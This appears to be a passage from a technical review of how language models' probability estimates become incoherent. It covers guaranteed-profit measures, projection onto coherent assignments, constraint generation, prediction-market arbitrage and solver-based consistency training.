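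The networks needed many examples of a rule before they applied it. In a world where two actions in a row always equal a third, networks that saw 31 examples of the rule got 2% of the test steps right. With 512 examples they got 62%, and with 922 they got 93%. No network learned to use the rule that repeating an action a set number of times (three, four or five) leads back to the start, even when the training paths went all the way around the loop.

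Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on family relations and successions among 512 people, taken from the database Wikidata with the names changed. They trained some models on sentences that named everyone, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences that left out the person in the middle, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". They also trained both groups on single facts. When asked to name a grandparent not stated in the training data, the first group was right about 1% of the time and the second 73%. For predecessors and successors, the second group was right 45% of the time.

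Neither group learned to infer a child from a parent. That inference is harder when a parent has several children, because it then has several right answers. In an artificial world, networks got 99% of such inferences right when each parent had one child, but only 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of having a second. Some of the success with grandparents may come from a shortcut, because the training sentences included the route from Dana to Vera. In the artificial version of this test, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% when the researchers removed such routes.

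The result most relevant to global coherence concerns inferences that depend on other inferences. Detkov and Thomson define the *depth* of a test step as the number of rounds of inference needed to reach it from the training data. In a world where the order of two actions does not matter, networks trained on paths of two steps got 95% of the test steps right at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. Beyond depth 4, accuracy was no better than chance.

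Training on paths of three steps raised accuracy at depth 2 to about 92%, and training on paths of four steps raised it to 95%. Even then, accuracy at the greatest depths levelled off at around 20%. Networks can therefore learn a general rule but fail to follow its consequences very far, although training on longer combinations helps.

Like Dragonevskiy's, these experiments changed their models' weights, but they scored only whether the most likely answer was correct. They did not measure probabilities or penalise contradictions, and the results on depth come only from artificial worlds.

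### What larger tests find in current models

Dragonevskiy tested his trained models on at most three answers at a time. Andrews and Sarkar measured the full guaranteed profit on larger sets of answers, using 15 models and 365,100 separate queries. Their models had no special consistency training, so the results show what larger tests can find, but not whether training on pairs would have removed it.

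For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, a model received 60 days of returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return. The possible returns fell into four ranges, and the questions covered all 14 events that can be built from them, such as "in the lowest range" or "in one of the two middle ranges". Each question was asked in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Answering 0.5 to all 14 questions would give a guaranteed profit of 0.25.

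The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones again tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a question 95% of the time, so random variation between sessions was not the main cause of its incoherence.

Questions that linked two stocks raised the profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024 on average. Adding questions can only raise the profit, so that increase alone does not say much. A better comparison held the number of questions at eight. Four asked for the probability that stock A would fall in each of its ranges, and four asked about A and B together. In the *linked* sets, the four joint events made up one of A's ranges exactly, as in

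P(A low) = P(A low, B low) + P(A low, B lower middle) + P(A low, B upper middle) + P(A low, B high)

so a rule tied five answers together. In the *dispersed* sets, each joint event belonged to a different range of A, and no such equation applied. Every joint event appeared equally often in both kinds of set, so faults between two answers had about the same chance of showing up in either. The profit was higher by 0.001 in the linked sets. In a similar comparison across two days, where the rule tied three answers together, it was higher by 0.002.

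These differences are small but larger than statistical noise, and are the most direct evidence here that rules covering more than two answers detect faults in a real model that looser rules miss. Andrews and Sarkar did not report how much of the total profit a bettor limited to pairs could have made.

The way the questions were asked made a much larger difference. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one session, the guaranteed profit fell to about the level that rounding alone would produce. Putting only a question and its negation in the same session reduced it less. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the profit, and the increase could be tenfold. A user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the remarks with the largest effect. The model can therefore produce coherent answers when it answers all the questions together, but does not reliably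 do so when it answers them one at a time.

### Combining answers from several models

Kotawala tested whether forecasts are coherent when no single model sees every question in a group. The study took questions from prediction markets and from Paleka and colleagues, and randomly assigned each question in a group to one of four models. A program made each model's own forecasts coherent before the answers were combined, so any remaining incoherence came from the combination.

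In one case from the same paper, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. Exactly one of the four sectors had to be right, so the probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 2.50. A bettor who sells a ticket on each sector at these prices collects 2.50, pays out 1 on the winner and keeps 1.50, or 0.375 per unit staked.

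A pairwise check would have caught this error. If the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 2.50, the average pair sums to 1.25, so at least one pair sums to more than 1. A pairwise check could miss a smaller error. For example, four probabilities of 0.375 sum to 1.50, but every pair sums to only 0.75.

Across 1,876 combined groups, the share with some incoherence depended on the rule:

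- 94% for sets of outcomes where exactly one must occur
- 66% for a claim and its negation
- 43% for "or"
- 33% for "and"

Only the negation groups are pairs, and the most frequent failures occurred in the sets where exactly one outcome must occur.

Differences between the models explain only part of this. When four separate runs of one model answered the questions instead, between 22% and 60% of the average incoherence remained, depending on the rule. Newer models did not remove the problem either. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was incoherent on 97.8% of the sets where exactly one outcome must occur, although the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. (This is the ordinary straight-line distance, not the guaranteed profit.)

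Kotawala also tried giving the models the rule on 20 of these sets. Each model first answered without being shown the other outcomes, then answered again after being given the full list, the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and the other models' first answers. The distance fell on 16 of the 20 sets, and the average fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but none of the sets became coherent. Each model now had the required total, but it still had to answer without the others' revised answers.

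## Methods that enforce consistency over many answers at once

Kotawala's models still gave incoherent probabilities after being given the rule, but an ordinary program can enforce the rule exactly. The program takes the stated probabilities and the rules that link them, and returns the nearest coherent assignment, which is called a *projection*. The probabilities for the four stock market sectors summed to 2.50, so projection subtracts 0.375 from each to bring the total to 1.

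### Projection and squared error

Projection also reduces the forecasts' total squared error. Let p be the stated probabilities, q the projected ones, and w the world that turns out to be the real one. Then

$$\sum_i (q_i-w_i)^2 \le \sum_i (p_i-w_i)^2 - \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$$

The inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem because the angle at q between the lines to p and to w is at least 90 degrees. The real world w is in the coherent set, and so is every point on the line from q to w. If the angle were less than 90 degrees, a small step from q towards w would come closer to p, and q would not be the nearest point. For the four sectors, the last term of the inequality is 4 × 0.375², or about 0.56, so the error falls by at least 0.14 per forecast whichever sector wins.

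*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a theorem by Predd and colleagues that extends this result to every *proper scoring rule*, a score that rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Each rule has its own measure of distance, so the nearest coherent answer depends on which rule the developer uses. If a model gives 0.5 and 0.9 to the same question on two occasions, the nearest coherent answer for both is 0.7 under the squared score and 0.75 under the logarithmic score.

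The guarantee holds only if the rules allow what actually happens. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 0.3 chance of winning, and a developer who believes that one of them must win raises each probability to one third. If a fourth candidate wins, the total squared error rises from 0.27 to 0.33. Kotawala found that projection improved the Brier score for negation, for "and" and for sets where exactly one outcome must occur. For "or", the score got worse by 0.003, which could be chance. Kotawala attributes this to some recorded outcomes that broke the "or" rule.

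Projection helped most in the quarter of cases farthest from coherence, where it improved the Brier score by 0.054. It produced no measurable gain in the half closest to coherence.

Kotawala also tried to repair the answers with language models. Across 100 sets where exactly one outcome must occur, the average distance from coherence was initially 0.214. Asking a language model to reconcile the answers cut this to 0.028 but made seven sets worse. Projection cut it to zero in about a millisecond per set. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, because the projection program received the rules directly while the language models had to infer them from text. An advanced reasoning model that could consult the other models repeatedly produced coherent answers in all 200 trials, but it needed nearly seven calls per question.

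### The guaranteed profit as a training loss

Projection leaves the model unchanged, so it will make the same mistakes next time. Andrews proposes training on the guaranteed profit G instead. The developer builds a batch of events from a list of worlds, so the logical links between the events are known in advance. The model gives a probability for each event, a linear program finds the bettor's best stakes, and the developer adds the resulting profit to the training loss.

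The stakes determine how training changes the answers. If the best stakes are unique, raising answer i by a small amount lowers G by that amount times bᵢ, the stake on event i. Training therefore raises the answers that the bettor buys and lowers those he sells. For the three candidates at 0.3, the bettor puts a third of his stake on each, so training raises all three answers equally, whereas pairwise penalties left them unchanged.

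This penalty depends only on the most profitable bet. If a batch contains two unrelated groups of incoherent answers, training does not correct the less profitable group until the profit from the other has fallen to the same level. Using the squared distance to the projection instead pushes every answer towards its projected value at the same time. Hess and Levine suggest a loss of this type for training probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's beliefs from its internal activations.

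Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles need not agree. He also recommends describing the same events in several ways, so that the penalty covers paraphrases. He has not tested the penalty in training.

The linear program takes polynomial time in the number of worlds and events, but the number of worlds can grow very quickly. With Andrews and Sarkar's four ranges for a stock's daily return, there are four worlds for one day and

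$$4^h$$

for h days. Five days give 1,024 worlds, ten give about a million, and twenty give about a trillion. The number of possible questions grows faster still, from 14 events for one day to 65,534 for two, so a batch can include only a small share of them.

### Adding worlds as needed

A program can often compute G without listing every world. In a method known as *constraint generation*, it starts with a few worlds, finds the best stakes against those, and then searches for the world where these stakes do worst. It adds that world to the list and repeats. For the three candidates at 0.3, the rounds could go as follows:

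| Possible winners on the list | Best bet per unit staked | Apparent guaranteed profit | Worst world for this bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy A | 0.70 | B wins |
| A, B | Sell C | 0.30 | C wins |
| A, B, C | Buy all three equally | 0.033 | None does worse |

The apparent profit never rises as the list grows, so a program that stops early still gives an upper bound on G. The answer is exact once no unlisted world is worse for the bettor than the worst one listed. The method saves no work when there are three worlds, but the program may need only a small share of them when there are millions.

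Searching for the worst world is the hard part, since it is the maximum satisfiability problem. The same difficulty appears in *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market* (2021), which uses constraint generation to match buyers and sellers of options on combinations of stocks. The program starts with a list containing only the case where every stock ends up worthless. In each round, it looks for final stock prices at which the current match breaks a constraint, and adds those prices to the list. Finding the best match is as hard as proving that a set of clauses has no solution, even if every option involves at most two stocks.

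### Prediction markets with 2⁶³ outcomes

This problem arises on a large scale in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell tickets on future events and a program called a market maker sets the prices. If the prices are incoherent, traders can make money without knowing anything about the events. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) studied a market on a 64-team college basketball tournament, which had 63 games and therefore 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, possible outcomes.

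An earlier method by Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) gives the market maker a fixed list of inequalities. For example, Duke and Cornell would meet in the fifth round if both got that far, so at most one of them could win five or more games, and their probabilities of doing so must sum to no more than 1. Whenever prices violate an inequality on the list, the market maker makes the profitable trade itself, which moves the prices until the inequality holds. The method is fast but removes only the incoherence that the list covers.

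Writing a good list is difficult because conditions that easily describe the possible worlds when variables must be 0 or 1 are often too weak when applied to probabilities. For example, the four clauses about senators X and Y cannot all be true together. "X votes yes or Y votes yes" becomes x + y ≥ 1, and the other three translate in the same way. No choice of 0s and 1s satisfies all four inequalities, but x = y = 0.5 does. A check based on these inequalities would therefore accept a model that assigns probability 1 to all four clauses, even though a bettor can make 0.25 per unit staked.

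Kroer and colleagues keep the restriction to 0 and 1 and use an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best solution in whole numbers. Their method starts from a set of coherent prices and considers the trade that would move the market from its current prices to those prices. The solver finds the world in which that trade pays least, and the method moves its coherent prices towards that world. Repeating these steps leads to the projection of the market's prices. The measure of distance matches the market maker's pricing formula, so the distance to the projection equals the most a trader can be sure of winning.

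If the solver-based method stops early, its prices are still coherent, though perhaps not the nearest coherent ones, because every set of prices it considers is an average of worlds. Stopping the inequality-based method early may leave prices incoherent, since they may satisfy only some of the inequalities. The solver can take exponential time in the worst case, so Kroer and colleagues suggest first using inequalities to remove as much incoherence as possible.

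They tested their method on 88,000 trades in about 5,000 kinds of ticket. Where projection was fast enough to use, it gave more accurate prices than the inequalities did. Where it was too slow, the solver could still quickly work out which tickets the finished games had already decided, and this information alone improved on the inequalities. The method was therefore useful in a very large market despite the worst-case hardness proof, although the market's questions all concerned one tournament with known rules.

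### Training against a bettor that searches

Training a model against an adversary has the same structure as constraint generation. The adversary looks for a profitable bet against the model's current answers, the developer adds that bet to the loss and updates the model, and the adversary searches again. Dragonevskiy's trained bettor worked this way, though it could choose only among pairs.

A constraint-generation program keeps every constraint it has found, whereas training on a new bet can undo the correction made for an earlier one. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping earlier bets in the training data. An exact solver can also establish that no violated constraint exists, whereas a neural network that finds none may have missed one.

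Andrews suggests having a second model propose new batches of questions based on the penalties from earlier batches. The linear program would then find the best bet within each batch exactly, and only the choice of batch would depend on the second model. The loss would still need other terms to prevent a collapse like the one in Dragonevskiy's runs.

### Claims in ordinary text

All these methods need machine-readable rules, which people or another model must supply for claims in ordinary text. BeliefBank, by Kassner and colleagues (2021), and ConCoRD, by Mitchell and colleagues (2022), combine such rules with a language model's answers and solve a maximum satisfiability problem. Each answer has a weight that reflects the model's confidence, and breaking a rule incurs a penalty. The solver picks the true/false labels that best fit the answers and rules.

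As He and colleagues explain, BeliefBank uses hand-written rules, while ConCoRD gets its rules from a model that judges pairs of sentences. Those pairwise judgments can miss larger conflicts, however good the solver is. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, give an example with three claims:

- The earth is flat.
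- The earth has a blue sky.
- Flat planets have red skies.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. An accurate pairwise judge would report no conflict, so the solver would accept all three.

Huntsman and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of each pair from 0 to 10. The models sometimes gave lower ratings to the pair about the flat earth and red skies. GPT-4 explained one rating of 5 by noting that the earth would then have a red sky. Neither claim in the pair is about the colour of the earth's sky, so the model had apparently used its own knowledge of the missing third claim, which it would not have for an unfamiliar planet.

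### Coherence graphs

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1998) proposed a way to choose among conflicting claims that also starts from pairs. Each pair gets a weight between −1 for inconsistent and +1 for consistent, and the task is to divide the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group. The score for a division is

$$-\sum_{u\ \text{accepted},\ v\ \text{rejected}} A_{uv}$$

where Aᵤᵥ is the weight between claims u and v. Separating inconsistent claims raises the score, and separating consistent ones lowers it. Finding the best division is the *maximum cut problem*. The divisions are the same as the ways that senators can split into two sides, so this is also the search for a bettor's worst world when his bets concern which senators disagree.

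Researchers used to build these graphs by hand. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) tested whether language models could recover a known graph from sentences, and got promising results from models designed for reasoning. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) then used language models to extract claims from real debates and build the graphs, and a program to find the best cut. For six claims from a 2025 White House meeting about the war in Ukraine, the program compared all 32 ways to divide them in two, and the best division put three claims on each side.

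Swapping the accepted and rejected groups doesn't change the score, so choosing which one to accept requires outside information. Huntsman accepted the group that contained a claim he considered an established fact.

The graph also treats inconsistent claims as exact opposites. For example, suppose three claims name Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia, and each pair has a weight of −1. Accepting only Canberra scores 2, but so does accepting both Sydney and Melbourne and rejecting Canberra. A maximum satisfiability solver avoids this error because its rules can forbid any two of the claims from both being true while allowing both to be false. Huntsman and Thomas note that the classical method has no natural way to relate three or more claims at once, and describe a more general version based on satisfiability.

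### Finding and removing a conflict

QXR, the method proposed by He and colleagues, uses a language model instead of a list of rules to check whether a whole group of claims can be true together. If the check fails, QXR searches for a *minimal conflict*, a group of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

Suppose the three claims about the flat earth are among 32 claims that are otherwise consistent. QXR divides the claims into two halves and checks each for consistency. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must include claims from each. QXR then keeps one half as background while it narrows the other to the claims necessary for the conflict. Afterwards, it narrows the first half in the same way.

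With a perfect judge, finding a conflict among k of n claims takes on the order of k log n questions. For three of 32 claims, k log₂ n is 15, although the actual number of questions can be a few times larger. Checking every pair would take 496 questions and still miss the conflict, while checking every triple would take 4,960.

QXR then removes at least one claim from every conflict it has found, trying to remove as few as possible, and checks the remaining claims again. He and colleagues compared QXR with asking the same model to pick the largest consistent group in a single step. They used sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER, and from RAMDocs, a collection of conflicting search results. The table gives some of the two methods' F1 scores, which combine the share of kept claims that were valid with the share of valid claims that were kept. A perfect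 score is 1.

| Collection | Model | Single step | QXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 |
| VitaminC | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| FEVER | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| FEVER | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| RAMDocs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.882 | 0.870 |
| RAMDocs | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.845 | 0.920 |

QXR usually did better because the single-step method removed too many valid claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims with the single-step method and 96% with QXR. QXR had no advantage when the model already did well with the single-step method, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on FEVER.

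These results provide little evidence about conflicts that pairwise checks would miss, because every planted conflict in the VitaminC sets is between two claims. QXR also depends on the judge's first answer about the whole set. If the judge wrongly labels the set consistent, as is likely with long contradictory rings, QXR stops immediately.

### Training on a solver's output

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) uses the output of such a search as training data. The method starts from a seed claim, which the model can write itself. The model then writes further claims that the seed implies or contradicts, and gives each claim a probability of being true. A program chooses the most probable set of true/false labels that is consistent with these implications and contradictions, and the developer trains the model on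 the claims labelled true. For fact-checking, the training data also includes the claims labelled false, marked as false.

For example, suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to the implied claim "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney" and 0.7 to the contradictory claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If the seed is true, the implied claim must be true and the contradictory one false, and the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the most probable labels are false for the implied claim and true for the contradictory one, and the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the seed false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

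Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. They used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over three runs:

| Method without labelled training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples | 71.7% |
| Training on seed claims only | 80.0% |
| Adding related claims without the consistency step | 77.5% |
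| Adding related claims with the consistency step | 83.5% |

The consistency step raised accuracy by six percentage points, and without it the additional claims did not improve on the seeds alone. This accuracy is measured on individual claims, so it doesn't show that the model's answers became coherent as a whole.

The constraints can also miss contradictions between new claims, because they link each new claim only to the seed. Suppose the model also writes "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" and gives it a probability of 0.55. Once the program has labelled the Sydney claim false, it can still label both the Canberra and Melbourne claims true and train the model on both. Akyürek and colleagues suggest extending the method to wider networks of claims and to probabilities instead of true/false labels.

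### Losses based on logic

A *semantic loss* trains the model without first choosing labels. It treats the claims as independent, each true with the probability the model assigns it, and penalises the probability that they break a rule, which can involve any number of claims. In *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023), a language model extracts family relations from text, and one program derives further relations from them. A second program computes the probability that the relations violate certain constraints, and this probability becomes part of the loss. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) takes a similar approach.

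This kind of loss suits facts better than forecasts. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, the answers are coherent. But the loss treats them as independent coin tosses, which would come out both true or both false 48% of the time, so it is well above zero. It reaches zero only when the model gives 1 to one of the claims and 0 to the other, so training would push a forecaster towards false certainty. Computing the loss exactly can also require summing over a very large number of possible worlds.

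Andrews cites several other studies in which training improved coherence. Betz and Richardson (2023) trained models on text the models had generated. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced inconsistencies in how a model's predictions changed as it sampled new data. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for forecasting real outcomes, and its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks still fell. Andrews points out that such studies use examples or selected checks, so they lack the assurance that a guaranteed profit of zero provides.

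### Existing answers and future answers

Projection and exact solvers can certify that the answers on a list are coherent, provided the rules are correct. If the existing answers are coherent, a new question always has an answer that is coherent with them, because any distribution that yields the old answers also gives the new event a probability. A system could therefore store its answers and make each new one coherent with them.

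However, the results would then depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a model would give each of three candidates a probability of 0.3 if asked about them separately. The first two that users ask about get 0.3, and the third has to get 0.4. Projecting all three together gives each one third, but it changes answers that users have already received.

Training can affect answers to questions that no one has listed, but it does not guarantee that those answers are consistent. Even the exact penalty, applied to every group of four senators, would not detect the inconsistency in the disagreement probabilities of 0.65. Larger batches detect more inconsistencies but require more computation.

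A developer can also combine the two approaches by training the model and then projecting each group of linked answers before anyone uses them. Projection makes the group coherent, and if training has worked, it changes the answers only slightly.
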